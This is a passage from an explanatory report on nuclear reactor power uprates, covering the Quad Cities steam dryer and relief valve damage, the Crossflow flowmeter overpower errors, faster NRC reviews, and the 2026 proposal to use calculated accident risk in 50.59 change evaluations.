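Power ascension also can't test most accident analyses. A month of normal operation at 3,450 MWt gives no direct evidence about whether the emergency pumps would have enough pressure after a pipe break. An operator can partly close this gap by deliberately tripping the turbine at the new full power and watching how the plant responds. This shows how the systems behave together, but it also stresses the equipment and causes the kind of disturbance that operators normally try to avoid. Operators may prefer to rely on computer models and results from similar plants. This is reasonable if the models have accurately predicted earlier disturbances at the same plant, but less reasonable if the uprate has replaced many of the systems that determine the response.

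### Waterford's approval with a condition

The NRC can approve an uprate while leaving one question unresolved. On April 15, 2005, it approved an 8 percent (275 MWt) increase for Waterford Unit 3, Entergy's pressurized water reactor near New Orleans. It was then the largest uprate the NRC had approved for a reactor of that type, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Entergy expected the plant's electrical capacity to rise from 1,075 to 1,143 megawatts.

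The approval depended on Entergy submitting a further amendment, subject to staff review and approval, to account for instrument uncertainty. This uncertainty matters because operators compare instrument readings with calculated limits. If a calculation requires a tank to hold at least 1,000 gallons and the gauge may be off by 20, operators need a reading of at least 1,020 to be sure the tank holds enough.

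With such a condition, the operator learns that the rest of its case is acceptable and can plan its modifications, while the NRC keeps control over the unresolved issue. Entergy had to obtain another amendment, so it could not settle the matter by promising in a letter to investigate.

A condition has the same weakness as a hearing held afterward, because work already done makes a refusal costly. Entergy planned to modify equipment such as the turbine and generator after its spring 2005 refueling outage. A condition therefore works better for a narrow question whose answer might adjust a few limits than for one that could show the whole uprate to be unsafe.

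### 172 approvals, and a long gap

The NRC has approved 172 uprates since 1977. Fidlow puts their total at 24,146 MWt, which is 57 MWt more than the NRC's own figure. The NRC's figure may leave out the last entry, a 59 MWt uprate at Millstone Unit 3 in November 2021.

| Kind of uprate | Main source of extra room | Number approved | Heat added (MWt) | Average (MWt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Better knowledge of the reactor's power | 73 | 3,456 | 47 |
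| Stretch | Existing design margin | 65 | 8,488 | 131 |
| Extended | New equipment and fuel arrangements | 34 | 12,203 | 359 |

Extended uprates make up a fifth of the approvals in Fidlow's count but half of the added heat. The NRC has not approved one since August 2017, when it allowed the three reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama to add 494 MWt each. It has not approved a stretch uprate since then either. Many of the staff who review the next large application may never have reviewed one before.

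In February 2026, Fidlow reported that no applications were pending. The NRC's *Pending Applications for Power Uprates* also lists none, but the agency last updated that page in November 2021, so it would not show a recent filing.

In March 2026 the NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* forecast 32 applications through 2032, of which 20 would be for extended uprates, 10 for measurement uprates and 2 for stretch uprates. Half of the 32 are expected in 2027. Together the uprates would add 7,336 megawatts of thermal power, or about 2,420 megawatts of electricity. The NRC's list of individual reactors has only 30 entries, however.

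### Why operators want more power now

Electricity demand from data centers is one reason for the revival. *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (Patel, 2026) describes a 20-year agreement covering 11 reactors. Constellation also agreed to add 30 megawatts at its Clinton plant in Illinois under a contract with Meta. The owners of the Salem plant in New Jersey plan to add 200 megawatts while one of them, PSEG Power, looks for data center customers, according to *PSEG Power plans 200-MW nuclear uprate as company eyes data center deals* (Howland, 2026). One of Salem's two reactors faces an extended outage because of degraded equipment.

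The Salem project also shows why electrical figures can mislead. At the usual ratio of about three units of heat to one of electricity, adding 200 megawatts of electricity requires about 600 MWt, or nearly 9 percent more heat from the two reactors. The NRC's forecast lists both as stretch uprates, which are usually no more than 7 percent. The owners may be counting on more efficient equipment for part of the gain, or they may have expanded their plans since March.

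Some nuclear contracts of this kind add no capacity. Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026) reports that the company signed contracts for about 920 megawatts in the second quarter. Only 30 of those megawatts would come from an uprate, at the Dresden plant in Illinois, for Walmart. The rest is power that Constellation's reactors already produce. The Google agreement in October was therefore a considerable change.

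The federal government is also offering money. The Department of Energy conditionally offered Constellation up to $5 billion to finance projects that include 1.1 gigawatts of uprates at eight plants (Patel, 2026, *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*). Some of these may be the same uprates that Google is supporting, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. Vistra, which owns plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, received a similar offer of up to $4.2 billion (Patel, 2026, *Vistra in Line for $4.2B DOE Loan Package to Uprate Nuclear Plants*).

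A May 2025 executive order set a goal of 5 gigawatts of uprates by 2030. The applications in the NRC's forecast would supply less than half of that even if the agency approved all of them, and some would arrive in 2030 or later. Efficiency uprates might make up part of the difference, but the goal looks out of reach unless operators have many more projects than they have disclosed.

### Shorter reviews

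The NRC now aims to finish its safety evaluation within 6 months after the acceptance review for a measurement uprate, 9 months for a stretch uprate and 12 months for an extended one. The agency first gave these targets in a May 2024 letter to the Nuclear Energy Institute, according to the NRC's *Power Uprate Review Readiness*. In 2005, Nuclear Engineering International reported that decisions generally took 6 to 8 months for measurement uprates and 12 to 16 for the larger kinds.

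To meet the targets, the staff plan to sort the parts of each application by how much attention they need. *Power Uprate Review Readiness*, Nakanishi's presentation for the NRC, describes three bins, for minimal, limited and comprehensive review. According to Cusumano's *Graded Approach to Power Uprate Reviews*, the bin depends on factors including changes in margin and in defense in depth, importance for risk, and closeness to a regulatory limit.

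This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, since a system that the uprate barely affects needs less review than the emergency cooling analysis. But the staff have to assign subjects to bins early, using margins that the operator has calculated. An error that overstates a margin could therefore also put the subject in the bin where reviewers are least likely to find the error. The staff could guard against this with fairly little extra work by fully reviewing a few subjects from the minimal bin, without telling the operator beforehand which ones.

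Operators also want to combine uprates with other requests, such as permission to use new fuel or to run for 24 months between refuelings. The NEI's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, an account of meetings with NRC staff in December 2025, predicts that combined or overlapping applications could bring projects into service years earlier. Reviewers could assess the plant as it will run, instead of assessing each change against a configuration that will soon change. But combined applications also give reviewers more to assess at a time when review schedules are getting shorter. At the same meetings, the staff said they expected the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to review only the first few uprates and any with unusual features.

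A faster review alone would save operators relatively little time. Cutting four months from a project that takes five to seven years shortens it by about 5 to 7 percent, and Fidlow identifies the supply of turbines, transformers and other large parts as a critical constraint. A deadline may help more by letting operators book an outage and order equipment with confidence.

For now, if the NRC misses a target date for finishing a review, the application is neither approved nor denied automatically. Executive Order 14300 calls for fixed deadlines, which the agency plans to set in a later rule. A fixed deadline would matter most in a case like the one with aging fuel, where the staff discovered late in the review that a model needed to change. They would then have to refuse the application, approve it with a condition, or accept an answer they had not had time to check.

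## What happened when approved power increases went wrong?

The NRC approved the Quad Cities uprate in December 2001. Exelon raised Unit 2's power the following March, and by July a part inside the reactor vessel had broken. Exelon repaired the part and raised power again, but found new damage less than a year later. The company did not install a fix that addressed the cause until 2006.

### What the reviewers relied on in 2001

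Exelon based its application on General Electric's standard method for large uprates. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended approval in *Core Power Uprates for Dresden Nuclear Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (2001), a letter that also covers Quad Cities. The committee noted that operators had already used the method at Monticello and Hatch in 1998 and at Duane Arnold in 2001.

These precedents were better evidence about how to review an application than about how equipment would last. Monticello's increase was 6.3 percent, compared with 17.8 percent at Quad Cities. The NRC had approved Duane Arnold's only that year, so there was little experience of running the plant at higher power. The load from turbulent steam rises with the square of the steam's speed, which rises roughly in proportion to power:

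- Monticello: 1.063² ≈ 1.13, or 13 percent more load
- Quad Cities: 1.178² ≈ 1.39, or 39 percent more load

At Quad Cities, parts without a safety function failed, and so did small components of safety equipment. The NRC (2004) later acknowledged that it and operators had paid less attention to these parts than to major safety equipment.

One committee member, Stephen Rosen, supported the uprate but wanted to require tests of how the plant responded to large disturbances at the new power, such as a sudden loss of the generator's load. He argued that the tests could reveal hidden flaws. General Electric's method had originally required them, but the company later decided that they were unnecessary if reactor pressure stayed the same, and the NRC's staff and the rest of the committee agreed for Quad Cities. The tests probably would not have revealed the flaw at Quad Cities, because Rosen wanted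 them done soon after the uprate and the damage took about three months to show.

### How steam can break a dryer

Steam leaving a boiling water reactor's core carries droplets of water that could wear down the turbine. Separators remove many of these droplets. The steam then passes through the steam dryer, a large stainless steel assembly with no moving parts at the top of the reactor vessel, where the remaining droplets strike metal vanes and drain back down.

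In Nuclear Engineering International's *When is a BWR like a Coke bottle?* (2010), John Hosler of the Electric Power Research Institute compared the problem at Quad Cities to blowing across the top of a bottle. Short pipes called standpipes branch off the main steam pipes and hold relief valves. As steam flows past the mouth of a standpipe, it forms swirls, called vortices, and it forms them more often as it speeds up. The steam inside the standpipe also has a natural frequency, which depends mainly on the pipe's length:

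natural frequency ≈ speed of sound ÷ (4 × length)

Sound travels through reactor steam at roughly 490 meters per second, so a standpipe 0.8 meters long would have a natural frequency of about 153 cycles per second. Suppose the steam forms 130 vortices per second at the old power. That rate doesn't match the natural frequency, so little happens. If the steam moves 17.8 percent faster, it forms about 153 vortices per second, and each one reinforces the vibration. This effect, called acoustic resonance, sends strong pressure waves back up the steam pipe, where they strike the dryer. The vibration is strong only near this steam speed and would fade if the steam went much faster, so measurements at lower power may give little warning of it.

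The waves do the most damage when they also match the natural frequency of some part of the dryer. According to an NRC inspection report (2003), General Electric found that waves of about 180 cycles per second matched the frequency of a cover plate on the Unit 2 dryer. At that rate, the plate would bend back and forth more than 15 million times a day.

The dryer isn't needed to prevent or control an accident, but it has to stay in one piece. A fragment could travel down a steam pipe and jam an isolation valve that must close or a relief valve that must open. It could also fall into the vessel and damage a pump. The NRC thought it very unlikely that loose parts would prevent a safe shutdown. But the vibration that broke the dryer also shook the relief valves, which proved to be the more serious problem.

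### The first failure

Exelon reconnected Unit 2 to the grid on March 5, 2002, and finished testing at higher power nine days later. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Snap, Crackle, & Pop* (2004) describes early signs of trouble. On March 29, workers shut the reactor down because vibration had caused leaks in the turbine's control system. During the restart, vibration broke a drain line on one of the steam pipes. Insulation and vibration monitors had also shaken loose from the pipes. Workers repaired the drain line, and the reactor returned to higher power.

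The clearest evidence about the dryer came from the amount of water in the steam, which the NRC inspectors reconstructed from plant records:

| Date in 2002 | Water in the steam | What Exelon did |
|---|---|---|
| March 14 | 0.03% | Sampled weekly, then monthly from May 22 |
| June 8 | 0.30% | Concluded that the dryer was probably degrading |
| June 18 | 0.40% | Continued at higher power |
| June 20 | 0.74% | Reduced power to the old limit of 2,511 MWt |
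| Early July | Up to 0.44% | Continued at the old limit |
| July 11 | Not reported | Shut the reactor down |

Operators also saw unexpected changes in pressure, water level and steam flow. Flow rose in one steam pipe and fell in the other three because a hole in the dryer gave steam a shorter path.

Exelon kept the unit at higher power for 12 days after it suspected a problem with the dryer, then ran it at the old power limit for another three weeks. The lower power reduced the strain on the dryer, but the steam could still carry broken pieces away. Exelon shut the reactor down when large differences in flow between the steam pipes left it unsure that the safety systems would work.

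Workers found that the quarter-inch-thick cover plate had broken. Fragments had reached a flow-measuring device and a screen in front of a turbine valve. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that at least one had passed through both isolation valves on its pipe and out of the containment. The fragments caused only scratches and gouges.

Exelon noticed the problem partly because of an unrelated improvement to the dryer. During the uprate outage, it had added 22 perforated plates, which reduced the usual water content of the steam from up to about 0.20 percent to 0.03 percent. A reading of 0.30 percent might not have stood out before that change. The NRC had not required visual inspections of the dryer in the years before, so its inspectors could not tell whether some cracking had begun at the old power level.

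### Why the next repairs failed

Exelon installed half-inch-thick cover plates, which no longer resonated with the pressure waves, and returned Unit 2 to higher power on July 23. But General Electric had analyzed only the part of the dryer around the broken plate, and the repair did not stop the waves.

The water content of the steam stayed at 0.03 percent until April 2003. On May 1 it appeared to be 0.317 percent. Chemists blamed the high reading on radioactive antimony that had entered the sample after a recent emergency shutdown. They were partly right, as the next day's reading was 0.16 percent. But that was still about five times the normal level, and the readings then began to rise.

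On May 10, Exelon decided to reduce power if the reading exceeded 0.35 percent, nearly 12 times the normal level. The company did so on May 28, when the reading reached 0.41 percent, and shut the reactor down two weeks later. Inspectors found a crack about nine feet long in the dryer's outer hood, but the parts repaired in 2002 were intact.

The NRC found a significant weakness in the evaluation that Exelon had used to justify running the reactor with a degraded dryer. Plant engineers assumed that the dryer was failing as it had in 2002, so they thought the stronger cover plates made large loose pieces unlikely. Corporate engineers suspected a new kind of failure that could produce such pieces. The two groups talked many times before Exelon approved the evaluation, but they never explored why their reasoning differed.

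For the second repair, General Electric modeled more of the dryer. The hood's natural frequency was 24 cycles per second, within the range at which swirling steam might make it vibrate. Workers installed inch-thick plates, which raised the frequency to 67, and added braces and a device to break up the swirls. General Electric calculated that the highest stress fell from 33,400 to 9,200 pounds per square inch, too low to cause fatigue cracks. NRC inspectors judged the repair adequate at least until the next refueling, although Exelon had not finished investigating the cause.

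In November 2003, Exelon found that Unit 1, which had also gone to higher power, was missing a piece of its dryer about 6.5 by 9 inches. Workers could not find the piece, but marks on a pump suggested that it had passed through the pump and settled at the bottom of the reactor vessel. Exelon evaluated the risk and restarted the reactor without recovering it.

By March 2004, after about eight months at higher power, Unit 2's dryer had cracked again, partly at braces added in the second repair. The NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon on Quad Cities Unit 2* (2004) lists ten concerns about the company's response. One is that engineers had estimated the load on the dryer by working backward from the cracks. That method gives a load large enough to explain the damage, but the dryer might face a larger one.

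Exelon had also treated the load as steady instead of vibrating. The NRC's inspectors had accepted this simplification in 2003, with a correction factor. The NRC's staff now concluded that Exelon was relying "primarily on questionable analyses." Both reactors ran at or below their old power limit from early 2004 until mid-2005.

### Was the plant an experiment?

In July 2004 the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, accused the NRC of allowing an experiment on boiling water reactors. David Lochbaum, the group's nuclear safety engineer, wrote that the initials EPU, for extended power uprate, really stood for "Experimental Power Uprate".

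Lochbaum's best evidence was Exelon's own statement to the NRC, after the 2002 failure, that the root cause was "a lack of industry experience and knowledge" of how vibrations caused by flow could break dryers. Exelon gave the same explanation in 2003. Lochbaum argued that the NRC was naive to assume that the only harmful effects were those already visible, and asked whether emergency equipment might also have suffered undetected damage.

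The industry and the NRC gave a less alarming account. Some dryers had cracked before any uprate, and fatigue cracking on this scale was rare. A panel of experts convened by General Electric considered how 37 dryer components might fail and rated the risk as low. NRC inspectors did not think the study was rigorous but found its results reasonable. Exelon had also reduced power each time it confirmed signs of serious damage.

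Lochbaum was right that Exelon twice returned Unit 2 to higher power based on an explanation it had not tested. Until 2005, the dryer also had no instruments to measure the loads on it, which made this a poor experiment. Calling it an "experiment" is unfair, though, if the word means that Exelon or the NRC expected the dryer to break.

### Damaged relief valves and a better repair

Exelon installed stronger dryers in both reactors in 2005. Workers lifting Unit 2's new dryer out of the vessel to fix a problem with its fit caught it on the supports and bent its base. General Electric, Exelon and an outside reviewer all judged the damage acceptable. In March 2006, inspectors found a branching crack about six feet long near one of the bends. Exelon's *Q2R18 Concerns Related to Steam Dryer* (2006) concluded that the bending had weakened the metal and that normal vibration had then cracked it.

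By then Exelon had found a more serious problem. Each reactor had four electromatic relief valves, which open to keep the vessel's pressure from rising too high. They can also lower the pressure quickly so that low-pressure emergency pumps can deliver water. In November 2003, workers had discovered a broken vent line on one of Unit 1's valves. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the break would have kept the valve from opening in an accident, and the reactor had run that way for nearly 110 days when its license allowed 14. Exelon blamed the way workers had installed the line, and it strengthened some of the valve's parts.

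This did not solve the problem. In December 2005, about six months after Unit 2 returned to higher power, workers inspected one of its relief valves because of an electrical fault and found badly worn parts. In later inspections, workers found damage to valves on both reactors, and one valve had lost a bolt.

The NRC (2006) called the discovery "fortuitous" in its inspection report because the valves would probably have deteriorated further if the electrical fault had not drawn attention to them. The agency later concluded that Unit 1 had probably operated for a time with several relief valves unable to work (NRC news release, 2006). It rated the violation as having low to moderate safety significance. Lochbaum had warned about this kind of hidden damage to emergency equipment 17 months earlier.

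Exelon's earlier repairs had mostly strengthened whatever had broken, so the pressure waves damaged something else. In spring 2006, Exelon dealt with the source of the vibration by fitting acoustic side branches, which change a standpipe's natural frequency and contain material that absorbs pressure waves. The NRC's executive director reported in *Status Report on Power Uprates* (Reyes, 2006) that the pressure waves in Unit 2's steam pipes were weaker than before at the same power. Exelon returned both reactors to higher power. Four years later, Hosler described the devices as very effective.

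### When the power reading is wrong

An error in measuring power is harder to notice than the dryer damage Exelon saw at Quad Cities, because operators rely on the same measurement to tell whether they are within their limit.

At Fort Calhoun, the NRC approved a measurement uprate from 1,500 to 1,524 MWt on January 16, 2004. Westinghouse, which supplied the ultrasonic flowmeter, then warned the plant's owner that the meter might not be accurate enough. The owner asked the NRC on May 7 to restore the old limit, and the NRC agreed a week later, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The reactor had never used the extra 24 MWt. The owner applied again for a similar increase in March 2005, according to Reyes.

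Exelon had already used the same type of meter for several years at two other Illinois plants, Byron and Braidwood. A conventional flowmeter can become dirty and read too high, so a reactor runs slightly below its limit without anyone realizing. Exelon used the ultrasonic meters to correct these readings and recover the lost power, not to justify an uprate. Operators could make this change themselves under 50.59, and NRC staff did not review how they installed the meters.

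Suppose the ultrasonic meter shows 1.7 percent less flow than the old one. The operator concludes that the old meter overstates flow and raises power by about 1.7 percent to reach the limit. But if the old meter was right, the reactor is now 1.7 percent above its limit, even though the corrected reading is exactly 100 percent of the limit.

In *Byron Thermal Power Measurement* (2003), Exelon's engineers told the NRC about early reasons to doubt the new meters. In 1999 the meters suggested a correction of about 2 percent at Byron but only 1 percent at Braidwood, a similar plant. Later uprates at the two plants also had different results. In February 2002, Exelon stopped using the corrections at Byron while it checked how quickly the reactors were using fuel, then restored them. An evaluation that October did not explain the difference between the plants. The engineer who carried it out dissented,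 but Exelon concluded that Byron was within its limits.

That conclusion was wrong. In 2003, technicians put another ultrasonic meter on the pipe that carries all of Unit 1's feedwater, and its results did not agree with those from the meters on the four smaller pipes. On August 28, the vendor told Byron about the discrepancy, and Exelon reduced power on both reactors, according to an NRC event notice. By the first estimate, Unit 2 had run about 0.6 percent above its limit.

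The final figures were much higher. Passehl's *Byron Station, Units 1 and 2 NRC Integrated Inspection Report* (2005) gives maximum power levels of 102.62 percent for Unit 1 and 101.88 percent for Unit 2, during periods between May 2000 and August 2003. Unit 1 therefore exceeded the 102 percent that operators commonly assume in emergency cooling analyses. NRC inspectors found that Exelon had missed several opportunities to discover the problem, but they rated its safety significance very low because it had not damaged the fuel tubes.

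The record for Braidwood is less definite. Exelon removed Unit 2's meters from service in August 2003 because they might have allowed the reactor to produce too much power. It kept Unit 1's in service at first because tests showed they were working properly, but later removed those too, according to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004).

The meters, sold under the name Crossflow, timed how long small eddies in the water took to pass between two ultrasonic beams. Noise from nearby equipment could contaminate the signal, and if this made the measured time too long, the flow appeared too low. According to bulletins that King (2006), an NRC engineer, sent to a colleague, Westinghouse detected the contamination at one of the affected reactors after a 5 percent uprate but could not tell whether it had existed before. Westinghouse advised plants to recheck their meters after any uprate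 larger than about 1.7 percent. A power increase may therefore disturb the instrument used to measure it.

Westinghouse at first believed that the fault was unique to Byron and Braidwood. But 30 US reactors were using the meter, and the NRC's *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment* eventually attributed excess power at six plants to it. In September 2007, the agency suspended its approval of the Crossflow method for new uses. It objected partly because Westinghouse had assumed that a meter calibrated in a laboratory would be equally accurate in a plant.

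The NRC (2007) let existing users keep using the meter because a few percent of extra power would only slightly worsen the accidents that operators analyze. That is true only while the other margins in those analyses remain. New users could no longer approve the meter themselves, because the suspension meant it no longer counted as an NRC-approved method.

### What changed for later uprates

When Exelon replaced the dryer in Quad Cities Unit 2 in 2005, it attached sensors to measure pressure, strain and movement. It also wrote a test procedure with 41 conditions, eight of them between the old limit and nearly full power. Exelon promised in *Commitments and Plans Related to Extended Power Uprate Operation* (2005) to hold at 2,511 MWt for 24 hours and share its data with the NRC before raising power further. If water in the steam exceeded 0.1 percent during the tests, Exelon would stop raising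 power and take another sample. In 2003 it had waited until the reading passed 0.35 percent.

Exelon also promised to return to the old power level if NRC managers were dissatisfied with the results and the company could not resolve their concerns within 14 days. An operator can change such commitments more easily than its license. They also didn't prevent the relief valve damage, which took months to develop.

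The NRC went further at Vermont Yankee, a boiling water reactor whose owner wanted 20 percent more power. It made some of the steam dryer monitoring requirements into license conditions. According to Reyes, the review took about 25 months and 10,000 staff hours, compared with goals of 12 months and 3,900 hours. It overran partly because the owner's submissions were incomplete, and the owner eventually sent more than 40 supplements.

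The NRC approved the uprate on March 2, 2006, and the owner began to raise power slowly. Gauges on the steam pipes measured strain, from which engineers estimated the load on the dryer. The readings reached preset limits at 105, 112.5 and 117.5 percent of the original power. At 117.5 percent, the amount of water in the steam also reached its limit. Each time, the owner stopped raising power, analyzed the stress on the dryer and reconsidered the limits, and NRC staff reviewed its work. Workers also inspected the plant during these stops. The reactor reached 120 percent on May 5, about nine weeks after the approval. Three days later, the owner tripped a pump to see how the plant would respond, the kind of test that Rosen had wanted at Quad Cities.

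The limits made the owner stop and explain its data at the right moments, which was a clear improvement on Quad Cities. Power still went up again after each review, which is defensible if the limits were set well below the level at which the dryer would crack and the new analysis was sound. But the stops offer much less protection if owners and reviewers come to expect that every limit will be raised.

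Some evidence suggests that the stricter approach worked. In 2010, Hosler said the industry had seen nothing else comparable to Quad Cities, and cited Vermont Yankee and Hope Creek, in New Jersey, as plants that had raised power without replacing their dryers. By then, the NRC required detailed dryer analysis and testing for uprates above 2 percent. It had also found that the first applications for Hope Creek and for Susquehanna, in Pennsylvania, did not address the dryer adequately, and their owners had to revise them.

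It is hard to know how much the stops and limits contributed to this success, because some of these plants might never have had a damaging resonance. A few years without damage are also weak evidence that fatigue won't cause cracks later. At Dresden, another Exelon plant in Illinois, strengthened dryers ran at higher power for several years without significant damage before inspectors found cracks in November 2005.

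## Should calculated risk decide which changes need permission?

An operator can use up much of a plant's safety margin through changes that each pass the 50.59 test. If each one uses the full 10 percent allowance for radiation doses, then after n changes:

remaining gap = original gap × 0.9ⁿ

After seven changes, about 48 percent of the gap remains (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Suppose the calculated dose starts at 100 rem, the limit is 300 rem and no lower guideline applies. The first change can add 20 rem and the seventh about 10.6, which brings the dose to about 204 rem. Because the steps keep shrinking, the dose never reaches the limit, but after 22 changes less than a tenth of the gap would be left.

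The factor of two that operators use for equipment malfunctions doesn't shrink in this way. If an operator doubled a component's likelihood of failure seven times, each time starting from the latest value, the component would be 128 times as likely to fail as at the start. Engineering codes and testing requirements would normally prevent this long before the seventh doubling.

Operators must update the safety analysis report at least every 24 months, so inspectors can compare editions to see how changes have accumulated, such as how far a calculated dose has risen. But each update also moves the starting point for the next change away from the figure the NRC originally reviewed. Operators regularly report the changes they approved themselves to the NRC, but these reports summarize each evaluation separately and don't have to add up the effects.

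NRC rules require a running total for one calculation, although 50.59 has no such requirement. Operators must add up how much successive corrections and changes to the emergency cooling analysis alter the highest predicted fuel temperature, and increases and decreases don't cancel out. If the sum exceeds 50°F, the operator must report it to the NRC within 30 days. Corrections of +20, −25 and +10°F would raise the predicted temperature by only 5°F overall, but the operator would have to report them because their sizes add up to 55°F.

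In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting operators judge some changes by their effect on the calculated risk of a serious accident. A single measure for the whole plant could make it easier to track how changes add up, but it could also let operators make more changes without permission.

### How engineers calculate the risk of an accident

A probabilistic risk assessment starts with events that could disrupt a plant, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power. Analysts estimate how often each event happens, then trace what would follow if various safety systems failed or staff made mistakes. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 50 years on average. Both emergency generators then fail in one case in 1,000, and staff fail to restore cooling in time in one of every ten of those cases. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is:

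0.02 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

That is once in 500,000 years. A full assessment adds up the frequencies of a very large number of sequences to get the core damage frequency. The large early release frequency counts only the sequences in which a large amount of radioactive material also escapes before people nearby can be protected.

To judge a proposed change, analysts run the model with and without it. If new controls raised the chance of losing both generators from 0.001 to 0.0012, the frequency of this sequence would rise by 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year, to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. That is one extra accident in 2.5 million years of operation.

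Risk assessment has an advantage over traditional accident analyses, which examine a fixed list of accidents and usually assume a single equipment failure. It can include human error and several failures at once, and may show that an apparently minor pump is the last protection in a fairly common sequence of events.

A risk calculation includes only the failures that analysts have thought of, and it usually estimates their likelihood from past experience. An assessment of San Onofre's new steam generators would probably have relied on the record of older ones, which had never suffered the vibration that wore out the tubes. At Quad Cities, an analyst would have had little reason to expect extra vibration in the steam dryer to change the core damage frequency, but the same vibration damaged the relief valves.

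### The existing limits on increases in risk

The NRC already has limits on calculated risk for changes that it reviews. The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the 2018 edition of Regulatory Guide 1.174, divides increases in core damage frequency into three bands:

| Increase per reactor-year | Usual term | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Very small | Considers it, unless the plant's total may be well above 10⁻⁴ |
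| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Small | Considers it if the operator can show that the total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | No special term | Does not normally consider it |

A total core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year means an average of one core damage accident in 10,000 years of operation. The corresponding limits for large early releases are ten times lower.

Even when a change falls within a permitted band, approval also requires the operator to comply with NRC rules or ask for an exemption, keep sufficient safety margins, maintain defense in depth, and monitor the plant after the change. Under the guide, operators should also track the cumulative effect of changes. An early version published by the NRC shows that the guide was meant for requests to the agency, such as license amendment applications. NRC staff would therefore see the operator's calculation and could question its assumptions before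 the change took effect.

In June, the NRC (2026) issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which sets out a similar risk-informed approach to evaluating changes at newer kinds of plant. According to *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, the 50.59 criteria may not fit some new plants well because much of their licensing basis will come from a risk assessment. Their operators must request exemptions and propose license conditions before using the alternative, which gives the NRC a chance to examine the arrangement at each plant.

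### What the NRC proposed in July 2026

The proposal for 50.59 is a small part of a package that the NRC (2026) announced on July 1 and that appeared in the Federal Register on July 16. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) wrote that the 553-page document may be the most consequential reform of reactor licensing in a generation.

The NRC's proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would add a paragraph, 50.59(e), for the two criteria on how often known accidents happen and how likely equipment is to malfunction. An operator could satisfy both by showing that a change has little effect on core damage frequency and large early release frequency, but would still have to apply the other six criteria as before. The new route would be voluntary, so operators could continue to rely on engineering judgment.

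The operator's risk model would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the NRC must already have accepted the model in an earlier application. The operator would also have to maintain defense in depth and safety margins. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, gives the numerical limits:

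| Measure | Increase from one change must be below | Plant total must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year |
| Large early release frequency | 5 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year |

The limit for a single change is half the top of the "very small" band in Regulatory Guide 1.174, so the new controls in the generator example, which add 4 × 10⁻⁷, would fall within the core damage limit.

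When the NRC rewrote 50.59 in 1999, it did not allow operators to use risk assessments in this way, but it left open the possibility of allowing it later. The NRC now argues that risk models are mature enough and that it already relies on them elsewhere, such as in its rules on maintenance and fire protection. It expects the new test to be more consistent and predictable than judgment alone, and to let both the agency and operators concentrate on changes that matter for safety. It also stresses that plants' existing accident analyses would remain in force, so it would not be relicensing plants on the basis of probabilities.

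This is a reasonable case, because engineers can easily disagree about whether an increase in accident frequency is "discernible", while analysts using the same model and inputs should get the same result. A number can also be easier for inspectors to check, as long as they can examine the model behind it.

The agency had not finalized the proposal by late November 2026. The reactor rule it finalized in October concerned the use of test data from government demonstration reactors, Newsroom America reported.

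### How far could the increases add up?

A limit on each change doesn't by itself restrict how many changes an operator makes. Suppose a plant starts with a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and each change adds 4 × 10⁻⁷:

(10⁻⁴ − 2 × 10⁻⁵) ÷ (4 × 10⁻⁷) = 200 changes

The 200th change would bring the plant to the total limit, which is five times its original calculated risk. An operator that made ten such changes a year would reach that limit in 20 years. After only 25 changes, the combined increase would be 10⁻⁵, and the NRC would not normally consider a single request for an increase larger than that.

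A real plant is unlikely to follow this path exactly, because many changes have no measurable effect on risk and some reduce it. The limit on the total would eventually stop the operator, which is an improvement on the present test for malfunctions. But a plant that starts at 2 × 10⁻⁵ could increase its risk fivefold before reaching the limit of 10⁻⁴, and the total includes earlier changes only if the operator has added them to its risk model.

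The NRC put its advice on applying the new paragraph in a draft guide, DG-1466. The agency's explanation of the rule doesn't mention a separate limit on the total increase an operator can approve for itself. Unless the final guidance sets one, operators could also split up large projects. Operators evaluate independent elements separately under 50.59, so three elements that each add 4 × 10⁻⁷ could each meet the limit for a single change, even though the whole project adds 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than twice that limit.

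Updating the risk model can also make room for more changes without improving anything in the plant. Suppose better data on pump failures reduce the plant's calculated total from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The operator then has room for 12 more changes of the same size. The update may be justified, since the old estimate could have been too high. But if operators are more eager to refine the parts of the model that look too pessimistic than the parts that look too optimistic, the total will drift downward. In its letter, the advisory committee raises concerns about the effect of such updates and about the quality and uncertainty of the models, but concludes that decades of peer reviews show that operators can manage these concerns.

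A running total like the one for emergency cooling calculations could be a fairly simple remedy. The NRC could require operators to add up every self-approved increase since the agency last reviewed the plant's risk, without subtracting decreases, and to apply for an amendment when the sum passes a set level. A level of 10⁻⁶ would allow only two changes of 4 × 10⁻⁷ before a review, while 10⁻⁵ would allow 25. Either level would let the NRC examine the pattern long before the plant's total approached 10⁻⁴.

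### Trading one risk for another

Operators must currently meet each criterion separately. Under the new route, 50.59(e), they would compare core damage frequency, which combines the effects on accidents and equipment, so an improvement could offset a deterioration within the same change.

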